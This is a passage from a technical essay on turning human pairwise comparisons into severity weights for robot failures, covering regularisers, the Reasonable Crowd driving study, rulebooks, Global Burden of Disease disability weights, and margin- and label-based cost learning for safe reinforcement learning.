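Unanimity is common even on matters of taste. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five people who compared images aesthetically all agreed on 42.4 per cent of the pairs. When Trynes (1993) asked 78 New Zealanders to compare ten crimes, from murder to cannabis use, so many pairs had unanimous or almost unanimous answers that the analysis needed a scaling method for incomplete data. The same problem will probably arise with the most severe robot failures, where the weights matter most.

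The usual remedy is a regulariser, an extra term that keeps the scores finite. A simple one adds a few imaginary answers to each side of a comparison. Suppose the judges compare a broken wrist only with a bruise, and the engineer exponentiates the scores:

| Imaginary answers added to each side | Broken wrist relative to a bruise | Broken wrist relative to a bump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | about 2,000 |
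| 0.5 | 201 | about 3,900 |
| 0.1 | 1,001 | about 19,500 |

The answers are the same in every row, so the regulariser alone determines the weight. If a policy breaks one wrist in 10,000 rollouts, these injuries add about 0.2 to its average cost when the regulariser adds one imaginary answer to each side, and about 1.95 when it adds 0.1 of an answer. The kitchen budget is 0.5, so the policy may pass with the first setting but is certain to fail with the second.

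Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk propose a more careful regulariser, which favours distances similar to those between the other pairs in the experiment. In their simulations, it reduced the tendency to overestimate distances, while discarding unanimous pairs led to underestimates. The regulariser is less suitable for a list with many small failures and one terrible one, because it assumes that the terrible one is about as far from its neighbours as the small ones are from each other.

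It is better to add intermediate outcomes, such as a sprained wrist, until the judges disagree about every neighbouring pair. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found that estimates become especially unreliable when more than about 91 per cent of judges agree. If no sensible intermediate outcome exists, the engineer should report that the regulariser determined the weight.

### Agreement as a measure of distance

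Both models place two outcomes further apart the more judges agree on which is worse. This is plausible when judges are unsure about small differences, but agreement can also be high when the difference is trivial. Almost everyone would say a bruise that is sore for eight days is worse than one that is sore for seven. The models would therefore put these bruises far apart, perhaps further than a bump and a broken cup. Including several levels of the same injury can stretch the scale in this way.

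The reverse can happen when people have strong but opposite views. If half the judges think revealing a secret is far worse than a bruise, and the other half think the bruise is far worse, the model gives the two outcomes equal scores.

Some evidence suggests that agreement reflects strength of feeling. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, when some people stated a stronger preference, another person was more likely to agree with them. But the analysis doesn't establish that the steps between levels of preference are equal, as severity weights would require. Papadimitriou and Brown similarly criticize the Bradley-Terry model for failing to capture "how much more preferable" one option is, and they add margins to address this. Li, Ruan and Geng argue that the Bradley-Terry model tends to underestimate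 average cost when a few rollouts are extremely costly.

The scores also depend on how consistent the judges are. Suppose clearer instructions made judges more consistent and doubled the differences between the scores, to about 0, 2 and 6. The ratio of the exponentiated scores for a bruise and a bump would rise from about 20 to about 380, even though nobody had changed their mind about how bad a bruise is.

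Disagreement is just as hard to interpret from the counts alone. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous answers to a forced choice reveal only which way people lean on average. When 73 of 100 judges call a broken cup worse than a bump, at least three situations could produce that result:

- Every judge is unsure and would choose the cup 73 per cent of the time.
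- Seventy-three judges always choose the cup, and the other 27 always choose the bump.
- Forty-six judges think the cup is worse, while 54 see no difference and guess, so that 27 of them choose the cup.

Asking the same judges again helps to distinguish the three cases, since two different judges would disagree about 39 per cent of the time in all of them. The same judge would also give different answers about 39 per cent of the time if every judge is unsure, but would never change answers if the group has a lasting split. Saravanan and colleagues show that lasting disagreement can be measured by subtracting the rate at which the same judge changes answers from the rate at which different judges disagree.

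Repeating a comparison doesn't show whether judges are unsure or see no difference, so the question also needs an "about equally bad" option. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk advise against using that option with their software, because counting each such answer as half a vote for each side made the distances too small in their simulations. Butler and Whelan describe an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that treats "about equally bad" as a third answer, with its own parameter for how often judges choose it.

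## A crowd's judgments of driving rule violations

Driving researchers have fitted one weight per kind of failure to a large set of human comparisons. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) collected and released 40,560 judgments of simulated drives. Researchers still use them, including for a 2026 benchmark discussed below. The failures are violations of driving rules, but fitting their weights is the same problem as fitting weights for household accidents in the kitchen.

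### What the annotators compared

The team, most of whom worked at the self-driving company Motional, prepared 92 traffic scenarios and 576 simulated drives through them. For each comparison, an annotator watched two videos of a car driving through the same scenario in different ways and picked the one with the more reasonable driving. Sixty-five people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared 1,682 pairs, with about 24 judgments per pair on average. All of them reported more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America and passed a test of easy pairs.

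Each drive also received 14 violation scores, one for each driving rule. A score of zero means the car followed the rule, and higher scores mean worse violations. For example, the score for hitting a pedestrian rises with the severity of the impact, and the score for driving on the wrong side of the road rises with how long the car stays there and how far over it goes. The car broke four rules per drive on average, and it broke none in only about 4 per cent of drives.

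Asking which is "more reasonable" is broader than asking which outcome is worse. An annotator could mark a car down for a reckless swerve that hurt nobody, so weights fitted to these answers reflect conduct as well as harm. The videos also didn't always show clearly whether a collision had happened, and other road users never reacted to the car.

### From votes to one weight per rule

The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to score each drive from the votes, then labelled each pair by which drive scored higher. The labels don't record the size of the majority, so a pair with an 18 to 16 vote can get the same label as one with a 33 to 1 vote.

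Logistic regression then fitted 14 weights, one per rule, to predict the labels from the violation scores. The model uses the same formula as the comparison of whole rollouts, with violation scores in place of counts, so it favours the drive with the lower weighted total. It has no constant term, so swapping the two drives reverses the prediction.

The weights are hard to compare because each applies to one unit of its rule's score. Measuring the gap to a parked car in centimetres instead of metres would make the score a hundred times larger and the weight roughly a hundred times smaller. The procedure also doesn't require the weights to be positive, and a negative weight would reward a violation. Helou and colleagues don't list the fitted weights, so an engineer would have to refit the model to the public data to check them.

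### Accuracy and disagreement

The researchers tested each model on scenarios not used in its training. For comparison, they trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and has no single weight per rule. They also tested a rulebook that experts had written without access to the data. It orders the rules by priority, so that any violation of a higher rule is worse than any amount of violation of a lower one. The rulebook couldn't rank 118 of the pairs, so a small decision tree trained on the data ranked those.

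| Model | All pairs | Majority of 60% or less | Majority above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |

The median annotator agreed with the labels 84.1 per cent of the time. Comparing this figure with the models' scores slightly favours the annotators, because their own votes helped set the labels. The differences between the models are small, given that each overall figure varied by two or three points across repeated tests.

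On the 180 most disputed pairs, logistic regression did little better than chance. Part of this drop comes from labels that a model can't be expected to predict reliably. If 55 per cent of all drivers preferred one drive, a sample of 24 would show a majority for the other about a quarter of the time.

Still, these are the pairs an engineer most needs to get right. In the kitchen, judges are most likely to split on comparisons near the break-even ratio, and those comparisons decide between P and Q. High overall accuracy can come mostly from easy pairs, and 763 of the 1,682 pairs here had majorities above 90 per cent.

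### A pedestrian or a vehicle

In one pair of drives, the car hit a vehicle in one and a pedestrian in the other. Twenty-nine of the 34 annotators who compared them found it more reasonable to hit the vehicle. Logistic regression and the random forest both ranked the drive with the pedestrian collision higher.

For logistic regression, this means the weighted total was lower for the drive that hit the pedestrian. The weight for hitting a pedestrian may have been too low, the impact may have had a small score, or other violations may have outweighed the collision. Helou and colleagues don't say which. The weight could have been too low because pedestrian collisions were rare in the data and the fit penalized large weights, which tends to shrink the weight of a rare violation. A car that hits a pedestrian has usually also come too close to one, so the fit could also have shifted some of the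 collision's weight to the clearance rules. But the random forest has no such weights and made the same mistake, so the weighted sum can't be the whole explanation.

The mistake lowers the accuracy score by only 0.06 percentage points, because each of the 1,682 pairs counts equally, including those about passing slightly too close to a parked car. The researchers could have given collisions more influence in training, but they pointed out that about 14 per cent of the pairs already included a collision. An engineer who fits weights to a crowd's answers should therefore keep a separate list of comparisons that the model must get right, and reject any fit that gets any of them wrong.

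Another remedy is to restrict the weights before fitting them. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, learn weights from pairwise comparisons but only allow weights that respect a given priority order of traffic rules. In a small study with simulated stop signs and pedestrian crossings, their method captured people's preferences about as well as existing methods and did notably better on safety. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) extends the approach to rankings and demonstrations, but someone still has to supply the priority order.

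### Rulebooks and slight breaches

The experts' rulebook got the pedestrian pair right because its top rule forbids hitting pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed rulebooks for self-driving cars at nuTonomy and described them in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rulebook can rank one rule above another, rank them equally, or leave them unranked relative to each other. An engineer may merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, so a rulebook can still need weights within a rank. The weighted cost used in the kitchen is the extreme case in which every rule has the same rank.

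A rulebook for the kitchen might give avoiding bruises priority over avoiding bumps. P would then rank above Q because P bruised nobody, even if P had bumped the cupboard 10,000 times. This suits an engineer who believes that no number of bumps could be as bad as one bruise.

The same strictness caused a clear error in the driving study. Annotators compared a drive in which the car went slightly onto the wrong side of the road with one in which it stayed on its own side but passed much too close to a vehicle on its right. The rulebook places staying on the correct side of the road above clearance from other vehicles, so the second drive ranked higher, but all 14 annotators chose the first. Helou and colleagues suggested ignoring a violation of a higher rule when it falls below a threshold learned from data.

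*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) builds such a threshold into each rule. The rule's score becomes max(ρ − γ, 0), where ρ is the risk of violation, such as the expected amount of violation, and γ is the threshold. Any risk below the threshold counts as zero, which lets the lower-priority rules decide.

Suppose the kitchen rulebook allows one bruise per hundred rollouts. Q exceeds the threshold by one, so P wins. If the rulebook allows three, both policies score zero on bruises, and Q wins because it has fewer bumps. The engineer no longer has to choose a weight, but the choice of threshold determines the winner just as a weight would. The ordering is also still strict above the threshold, so if the threshold is three, a policy with 3.1 bruises per hundred rollouts would lose to one with three, however many cupboards the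 second policy bumped.

The order of the rules can also reflect blame. In an experiment by Censi and colleagues, a car couldn't avoid hitting one of two vehicles. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, the car stayed in its lane, even though the collision would be faster. Such a rulebook may be right for liability, but it doesn't rank outcomes by severity. Censi and colleagues thought that national regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability, after public debate.

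### A rulebook tested on the same judgments in 2026

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) wrote a new rulebook for *ScenicRules*, a benchmark for self-driving systems, and tested it on the Reasonable Crowd data. They sorted the rules into groups and ranked the groups, with collisions and other immediate dangers at the top. Without any fitting to the data, this rulebook matched the crowd's labels on 80.9 per cent of pairs, compared with 79.1 per cent for the earlier logistic regression. Tuning the thresholds inside the rules, such as the minimum distance from other cars, raised agreement to 81.8 per cent on scenarios left out of the tuning.

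Redefining a violation can matter as much as changing a priority. The original rule required the whole car to stay on the correct side of the road. When Chang and colleagues required only the centre of the car to do so, the rulebook's choice changed on 69 pairs and agreement fell to 78.95 per cent. Changing how the rules classify vehicles as in front of the car or beside it altered only 23 choices. But in 251 cases a different rule now determined the choice, even though the choice itself often stayed the same.

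Helou and colleagues also found pairs of drives in which the scoring was the likely problem. In one pair, 33 of 34 annotators preferred the drive with the higher violation score on the rule about keeping clear of pedestrians on the road, apparently because the car in the other drive was going much faster. The score didn't depend enough on speed. Changing the rule's weight wouldn't fix this, because both drives broke the same rule and the score ranked them in the wrong order.

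Agreement rose further, to between 85 and 86 per cent, when Chang and colleagues chose a separate priority order for each scenario. They take this as evidence that people's priorities depend on context. But their algorithm keeps a change in the order if it increases agreement with the labelled pairs. They describe no held-out pairs for this test, so the orders were scored on the same judgments used to choose them.

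With the top group fixed, the other four can be arranged in 24 ways, and a scenario has only about 18 pairs on average, so choosing the best order for each scenario will often gain a pair or two by luck. The improvement from 80.97 to 85.97 per cent is 84 pairs, or less than one per scenario. A fairer test would choose the order using some of a scenario's pairs and score it on the rest.

One of the tuned scenarios does suggest a real pattern. Several pedestrians walk up close to the car. Under the original rulebook, the car should change lanes to give them more room, but most annotators preferred it to hold its course. Chang and colleagues suggest that people were considering who had caused the close approach. If so, the scenario requires a rule that distinguishes the car's violations from other people's, rather than a different priority order.

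*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for the role of context. People judged whether real human driving was reasonable in 33,577 short clips. The researchers compared a standard score, which gives each rule a fixed weight, with a system in which a vision-language model first decides which rules apply to the scene. On 1,083 test clips, the standard score ranked a reasonable clip above an unreasonable one 58 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the system that could switch rules off. The gap is probably smaller in ordinary driving, because the researchers selected moments when human drivers scored low on the standard rules.

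### Writing a priority order as weights

Chang and colleagues also convert a rulebook into numbers by giving each rule an error weight of 2^m, where m is the number of lower-priority rules. A drive's error value is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks. With four rules in strict order, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking only the top rule gives a higher error value (8) than breaking the other three together (7). *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) builds a reward on the same principle.

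This works for comparing two drives when each rule is either broken or kept. It can fail when someone averages the error values over many drives, as *ScenicRules* does when reporting results for driving systems. With only two rules in the kitchen, a bruise has a weight of 2 and a bump 1. If every failure falls in a different rollout, P's total is 38 and Q's is 6, so Q looks safer even though P ranks higher under the rulebook.

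The weights also depend on the length of the list. If the engineer adds three rules that rank between bruises and bumps, the weight of a bruise rises to 16, and Q still has the lower total. A fourth rule raises the weight to 32, and P then has the lower total. This happens even if neither policy breaks the new rules and nobody has made a new judgment about bruises.

Enough bumps outweigh a bruise at any finite weight, so a larger weight on bruises would only raise the number of bumps needed. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lexicographic Descent* that when violations vary continuously, no single number can represent a strict priority order over all possible outcomes. Their method instead shrinks the relative weights of the lower rules towards zero as a planner searches for the best trajectory.

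Weights taken from a planner's code may not express severity. In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) studied when a weighted sum leads a simulated car to the same trajectory as a rulebook. Engineers often use widely separated weights, such as 100, 10 and 1 for successive priority levels. Hajieghrary and colleagues calculated weights that were nearly equal across the levels in nine of eleven types of scenario. A weight only has to be large enough for the penalty to outweigh what the car would gain by breaking the rule at that moment. No single set of weights worked at every moment the researchers sampled from a drive.

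## Anchoring the scale: how disability weights were set

Pairwise comparisons alone don't fix the zero or the unit of a severity scale. An engineer can fix both by assigning set values to certain outcomes, called anchor outcomes, and measuring the others against them. The largest project of this kind is part of the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), which estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury. Its disability weights run from 0 for full health to 1 for death.

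A disability weight applies to time spent in a health state. One way to calculate the loss is to multiply the number of new cases by the weight and by the average duration in years (von der Lippe, Devleesschauwer and colleagues, 2020, *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*). Four years with a weight of 0.25 therefore count the same as one year of life lost.

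### The panel of ten

Ten health experts set the weights that the GBD published in 1996. *Disability Weights* (Kaufman, 2014) describes how they met in Geneva and discussed person trade-offs, such as whether to cure 1,000 people of one condition or 2,000 people of another. They agreed on weights for 22 conditions, then placed several hundred others by comparing them with those 22.

Critics objected that the judgments came from a few professionals when they should reflect the public's views. They also raised ethical concerns about the trade-off questions, and it wasn't clear whether the weights measured health or general wellbeing. Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) write in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* that professionals judging a condition may also be thinking of other illnesses that usually accompany it. The average weights from nine other panels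 correlated well with Geneva's, but those panels were also made up of experts.

### Which person is healthier?

Salomon and colleagues replaced the panel with members of the public. They first wrote short descriptions of 220 health states in everyday language, covering the main symptoms and what the person could no longer do, but usually not the cause. The descriptions of drug dependence did mention drugs, and the weights for those states were higher than in earlier work, perhaps because some judges disapproved of drug use.

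The weight also depends on which symptoms the description includes. The 2010 weight for a treated spinal injury below the neck was 0.047. When researchers later added incontinence to the description for a European survey, the weight was 0.298.

Each question described two people and asked which was healthier. The researchers surveyed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 through an open website. People in the household surveys answered 15 questions each, all about lifelong conditions, so that they wouldn't confuse how bad a condition was with how long it lasted. The researchers used probit regression, which fits Thurstone's model, to turn 379,492 answers into scores.

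The scores from each country correlated with the pooled scores at 0.9 or higher, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. This is strong evidence that people in very different places agree about which conditions are worse. But Kaufman points out that the correlations don't show how bad people think the conditions are compared with death. If Indonesians thought the worst conditions were 10 per cent as bad as death and Peruvians thought they were 90 per cent as bad, the two sets of scores could still correlate perfectly.

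### Lives saved against illnesses prevented

To place the scores between 0 and 1, Salomon and colleagues asked some of the web participants trade-off questions about 30 of the health states. Each question described one health programme that had prevented 1,000 people from getting a rapidly fatal illness, and another that had prevented between 1,500 and 10,000 people from getting an illness that isn't fatal but causes lifelong problems. Participants chose the programme they thought had the greater overall benefit to health.

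Suppose someone considers preventing 1,000 deaths as good as preventing 4,000 cases of blindness. Blindness then has a weight of 1,000/4,000, or 0.25. The question gives the scale a true zero because preventing a harmless condition has no benefit for any number of people.

The researchers used these answers to fit a line linking the scores to the weights. If s is the severity score and w the weight, the line has the form

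ln(w / (1 − w)) = a + bs.

The left-hand side keeps every weight between 0 and 1. For small weights it is almost the same as ln(w), so the method comes close to exponentiating the scores. Here the trade-off answers determine b, whereas the kitchen example exponentiated the scores directly, which assumed that b was 1.

Most injuries a household robot might cause have weights outside the range these questions covered. Indifference at 10,000 people implies a weight of 0.1, and indifference at 1,500 people implies a weight of 0.67. An answer can therefore show that a weight is below 0.1, but not how far below. Of the 220 weights published for 2010, 101 are below 0.1, including 0.005 for an open wound and 0.025 for a broken hand. Those low values depend heavily on the shape of the fitted line.

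The trade-off answers also came only from the web participants, 93 per cent of whom had higher education. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people in different countries make similar trade-offs between illness and death.

### What to do when people can't answer the trade-off question

The same question failed with ordinary internet panels. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015) surveyed adults in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Raising the number of illnesses prevented from 1,500 to 10,000 should have made the second programme much more attractive. The share choosing it rose by only 12 percentage points among people with the least education and by 19 among those with the most. The severity of the illness made little difference either. Haagsma and colleagues thought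 that many people had answered at random.

Random answers bias the results as well as adding noise. If half the judges guess, at least a quarter of all judges will choose to prevent a trivial illness rather than deaths, which makes the illness look more serious than anybody thinks it is.

Haagsma and colleagues therefore dropped their trade-off data. They fitted a flexible curve between their comparison scores and the 2010 weights for the 172 states in both surveys, and read the European weights off the curve. The European judgments still determined which conditions were worse, but the earlier survey determined how far each was from death on the scale. Because the 2010 weights had set the scale, the finding that 141 of the 172 European weights fell within the 2010 uncertainty intervals is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds.

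In *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, Haagsma and Charalampous (2024) didn't ask trade-off questions because earlier web surveys had produced such poor answers to them. Instead, they fitted comparisons made by 3,994 people to the global weights from 2013. They acknowledge that the resulting Dutch weights don't reflect Dutch opinion on how any illness compares with death.

Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, tried to avoid both trade-offs and borrowing by adding "full health" and "being dead" to the states in the pairwise comparisons. They then rescaled the probit model's predicted probabilities so that full health had a weight of 0 and being dead a weight of 1.

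This is the simplest method, and it put the levels of severity in a sensible order. The Korean weights for hearing loss rise steadily from 0.138 for mild to 0.669 for complete, while the 2010 weights for severe, profound and complete loss are almost equal. But the weights are much too large to use in a sum. An open wound has a weight of 0.208, so five years with one would count as slightly worse than losing a year of life. Even a state described as having no problems with movement, self-care, usual activities, pain or mood has a weight of 0.116.

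The likely reason is that the probit model infers how far apart two conditions are from how much people agree on which is healthier. Nearly everyone will say that a person with a wound or a broken leg is healthier than a dead one, so comparisons with death add little information about how far apart the two injuries are. Ock and colleagues defend the 0.116 by noting that a standard Korean formula for valuing health also contains a constant (0.096). A constant may improve the fit, but adding it to every weight can change which policy looks safer, as it did in the kitchen example.

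The Korean team also combined the comparisons with trade-off answers from their web survey, which gave all 220 of the GBD states weights between 0.2 and 0.5. This set correlated with the global weights slightly better than any other they produced (0.802), although its weight for the worst spinal injury was less than twice its weight for an open wound.

### High correlation, different ratios

The Japanese survey shows most clearly why weights should not be judged by their correlation with another set. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* (Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) reports answers from 37,318 people. Respondents' trade-off answers hovered around 50 per cent whatever the illness, so the researchers used the 2010 trade-off data to set the scale. The Japanese weights had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the global weights from 2013. Yet 55 of the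 226 weights differed by more than a factor of two, and 41 of those were higher in Japan.

The largest differences were in minor injuries. Losing a toe had a weight of 0.080 in Japan and 0.006 in the global set, a factor of 13, and the factor for losing a finger was 12. Such differences hardly affect a correlation across the whole range from hay fever to paralysis, but a robot that pinches fingers would get a very different score depending on which set was used.

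Translation may explain some of the gap. In four of the 28 conditions with several levels of severity, the Japanese weights were out of order. For example, a moderate infection was weighted as worse than a severe one. But translation errors are unlikely to explain why so many injuries had higher weights, and an earlier study of 14 countries also found that amputation ranked relatively high in Japan.

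To say how much worse a broken wrist is than a bruise, an engineer needs the ratio of their disability weights. None of the surveys includes a bruise, so the table uses a short-term open wound instead. For the broken wrist, it uses a short-term forearm fracture. The last column assumes that the wound lasts a week and that a person who dies loses 40 years of life.

| Survey | Open wound | Broken forearm | Forearm relative to wound | Week-long wounds equal to one death |
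|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global, 2010 | 0.005 | 0.065 | 13 | about 417,000 |
| Four European countries | 0.007 | 0.030 | 4.3 | about 298,000 |
| Netherlands | 0.008 | 0.029 | 3.6 | about 261,000 |
| Japan | 0.035 | 0.081 | 2.3 | about 60,000 |
| South Korea, comparisons only | 0.208 | 0.421 | 2.0 | about 10,000 |

Some of this variation is noise. The 2010 interval for an open wound runs from 0.002 to 0.013, which by itself allows a ratio between 5 and 32. The Korean ratio also depends on the scale's doubtful zero point. Subtracting 0.116, the weight of the state with no problems, from every weight raises the ratio from 2.0 to 3.3.

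The comparison must also account for duration. If a broken wrist takes eight weeks to heal and a bruise takes one, the ratios in the table must be multiplied by eight, which makes a broken wrist between 16 and 104 times as bad as a bruise. This wide range comes from people's judgments rather than from the choice of a regulariser.

Researchers can also ask people who have had the injuries. *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort* (Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues, 2016) derived weights from health questionnaires from 29,770 injured people. With this method, judges don't have to imagine an injury from a short description.

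### A trade-off question for the kitchen

The kitchen engineer can ask how many bumps avoided are worth one bruise avoided. A question modelled on the health programmes might read:

> Two changes to a household robot cost the same. Change A would prevent 100 visitors from getting a bruised hand that is sore for a week and then heals completely. Change B would prevent a small scratch on one cupboard door in each of 1,800 homes. Which change prevents more harm?

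Different judges should see different numbers of homes, such as 500, 1,000, 1,800, 3,000 and 10,000. If a bump has a weight of 1, the weight of a bruise is the number of homes at which judges split evenly between the two changes, divided by 100. Spreading the scratches over many homes makes it more reasonable to add them up, since nobody has 18 scratched doors.

Suppose 44 per cent of judges choose change B at 1,800 homes and 56 per cent at 3,000. The halfway point on a logarithmic scale is about 2,300 homes, so a bruise has a weight of about 23. Q's total severity is then 48 and P's is 38, which makes P the safer policy.

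The answer also helps to convert the Bradley-Terry scores, which were about 0 for a bump, 1 for a broken cup and 3 for a bruise, into weights. If the logarithm of the weight rises linearly with the score, as it nearly does for small disability weights, the cup gets a weight of about 2.8. If the weight itself rises linearly, the cup gets about 8.3. Both lines pass through the points for the bump and the bruise, so the engineer needs another trade-off question comparing cups with bumps to choose between them. Salomon and colleagues had 30 such points to fit.

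Before using the answers, the engineer should check that the share choosing change B rises clearly with the number of homes. Suppose it rises only from 47 per cent at 1,000 homes to 53 per cent at 10,000. The point where it reaches 50 per cent gives a bruise a weight of about 32, which favours P. If both shares were three points higher, the weight would be 10, which favours Q, and if both were three points lower, it would be 100. With 100 judges per number, each share has a standard error of about five points, so sampling error alone could change which policy looks safer. The surveys in Europe and Japan suggest that a cheap internet panel could well give such flat answers, so the money is probably better spent on fewer interviews, with time to explain the question.

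### Why property doesn't fit on the health scale

The kitchen question had to compare bruises with bumps directly because disability weights only cover losses of health. A scratched cupboard leaves everyone in full health, so its disability weight is 0. On that scale, P's failures total 0 and Q's total more than 0, so P would rate as safer however many cupboards it scratched. A broken cup also has a weight of 0, and so does revealing a secret to a visitor, unless the revelation makes somebody ill.

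Property damage can't simply be added to a scale that runs from health to death either. Death can serve as the top of the health scale because the method assumes that no state of health is worse for a person. Property damage has no maximum, since a robot that burns down one house could have burned down more. The question "Which person is healthier?" also can't be used to compare outcomes when one of them is a scratched door.

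The engineer therefore has to ask which outcome is worse, and this changes what the weights measure. Salomon and colleagues asked about loss of health rather than wellbeing because they expected judgments of health to vary less between societies. This choice may be one reason the weight for blindness fell from 0.60 in the older weights to about 0.20. How much a scratched door matters depends on circumstances, such as whether the person rents the kitchen and could lose a deposit, so the agreement found between countries is weak evidence that people would agree about a list that mixes injuries with property damage.

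Disability weights can still help with the injuries on such a list. The engineer can use them to set the ratios between injuries, after allowing for duration, and then use the trade-off between bruises and bumps to connect the injuries to the property damage. If a bruise is as bad as 23 bumps and a broken wrist is 16 to 104 times as bad as a bruise, the wrist is as bad as about 370 to 2,400 bumps. Every injury weight depends on that one trade-off, so it needs checking with a different pair, such as sprained wrists and broken cups. Money, which expert panels often use, could also serve as the common unit.

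## Learning cost size from margins and safe-or-unsafe labels

Trade-off questions suit an engineer who has a short list of failures. Researchers who train robots often have no such list. Instead, they use comparisons of whole rollouts to fit a cost function, usually a neural network, that assigns a cost to each moment of a rollout. Training then keeps the average learned cost under a limit, so the sizes of the costs matter as well as their order. Two cost functions can rank every rollout the same way yet put the same policy's average cost on opposite sides of the limit.

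Comparisons alone give little information about the size of costs, so researchers add either an estimate of how much two rollouts differ in cost or a label marking a single rollout as safe or unsafe. In most of this research, the answers were computed from a simulator's true cost rather than given by people. The results are therefore easy to check, but they don't show how people would have answered.

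### Stated margins

A margin is a stated or assumed amount by which one outcome is worse than another. Papadimitriou and Brown subtract it inside the Bradley-Terry formula. If we leave out the reward for doing the task, their model is

P(A worse than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β(C(A) − C(B)) − m)),

where C is the average cost per time step and m is the margin. With a margin, the model predicts an even split only when A's cost is already higher by m/β, so the fit has to move the costs further apart to explain the same answers. If 95 of 100 judges call a bruise worse than a bump, the fitted gap is 2.94 in units of 1/β without a margin, and 4.94 with a margin of 2. The extra 2 comes entirely from whoever chose the margin.

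Papadimitriou and Brown tested this on a simulated point that moves across a plane towards a goal. The true penalty was −10 for entering an orange region and −100 for entering a red one. They gave the algorithm the ordinary reward but not the penalties. Trained policies produced the demonstrations, 60 in each of three groups (good, bad and very bad). Each demonstration ranks above every demonstration in a worse group, which gives 10,800 pairwise comparisons. These comparisons all follow from the order of the three groups, so they are far from 10,800 independent judgments.

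With all margins set to zero, the method correctly identified the two regions as constraints but underestimated the red penalty. The logistic curve helps explain why. Once the red demonstrations score clearly below the orange ones, the model predicts the ranking almost perfectly, so a larger red penalty barely improves the fit. A simpler method, which couldn't switch individual features off as constraints, also gave weight to features that should have had none.

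The researchers then assumed that the gap between the bad and very bad groups was about four times the gap between the good and bad ones. They tried several sets of margins and kept one whose fitted gaps had roughly that ratio, which improved the inferred penalties considerably. The assumed ratio matches the true rewards, but no expert provided it. The test therefore shows that a correct ratio can improve the inferred penalties, but it gives no evidence that people can supply one.

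The figure also describes whole demonstrations, not the penalties themselves, which differed by a factor of ten. In a second test, with a simulated robot arm, the penalties were −20 and −100, but the assumed statement was that the two gaps were about equal. A demonstration's score depends on the penalties, how long the robot stays in each region, and how it approaches the goal. Anyone who wants severity weights from this kind of statement should ask about rollouts that differ in a single failure.

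In the kitchen, an expert could compare three rollouts: one without failures, one with a single bump and one with a single bruise. The rollout without failures has a cost of 0 and a bump has a weight of 1. If the gap from bump to bruise is g times the gap from no failure to bump, a bruise has a weight of 1 + g. The break-even ratio of 18 corresponds to a g of 17. If the expert answered "about four times", a bruise would have a weight of 5, and the totals would be 12 for Q and 38 for P. The expert only needs to say here whether the second gap is more or less than 17 times the first, not give an exact number.

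### Answers on a slider

A slider lets a judge show which of two rollouts is worse and by how much. The judge drags a marker from the middle ("equally bad") towards the worse rollout, and drags it further if the difference is larger. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of answer in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, but Papadimitriou and Brown point out that the paper didn't cover constraints.

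The simplest way to read a slider is to treat the distance from the middle as proportional to the difference in cost. Suppose each end is at distance 1 from the middle, and a judge who compares each failure with a clean rollout puts the bump at 0.05 and the bruise at 0.90. The bruise is then 18 times as bad as the bump, which is exactly the break-even ratio. If the judge had put the bump at 0.04, the ratio would be 22.5, which favours P, and at 0.06 it would be 15, which favours Q. Few people can place a marker that precisely or would claim to have such a precise opinion.

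The slider's range is also limited, so a judge who has already put a bruise at 0.90 has almost no room left for a broken wrist. The seven-point scale in the Hertfordshire survey had the same problem with large ratios. Sliders therefore work better for comparing failures of similar severity. When failures differ a lot, the engineer can keep the marker near the middle by putting several of the less severe ones on one side, as in the question about one bruise and 18 scratches.

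### A label as a comparison with the limit

A safe-or-unsafe label requires less of the judge, who sees one rollout and says whether it was acceptable. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li and colleagues treat this answer as a pairwise comparison between the rollout and a hypothetical one exactly at the limit.

Write Ĉ for the learned cost, measured so that the limit is at 0. The hypothetical rollout then has a learned cost of 0, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that it is worse than the real one:

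P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^Ĉ).

A rollout exactly at the limit has an even chance of either label. Maximum likelihood turns these label probabilities into a loss, which training minimizes. A safe label adds ln(1 + e^Ĉ) to the loss, and an unsafe label adds ln(1 + e^−Ĉ). At a learned cost of 2, an unsafe label adds only 0.13, because it is likely under the model, while a safe label adds 2.13. Li and colleagues add this loss to the usual one for comparisons.

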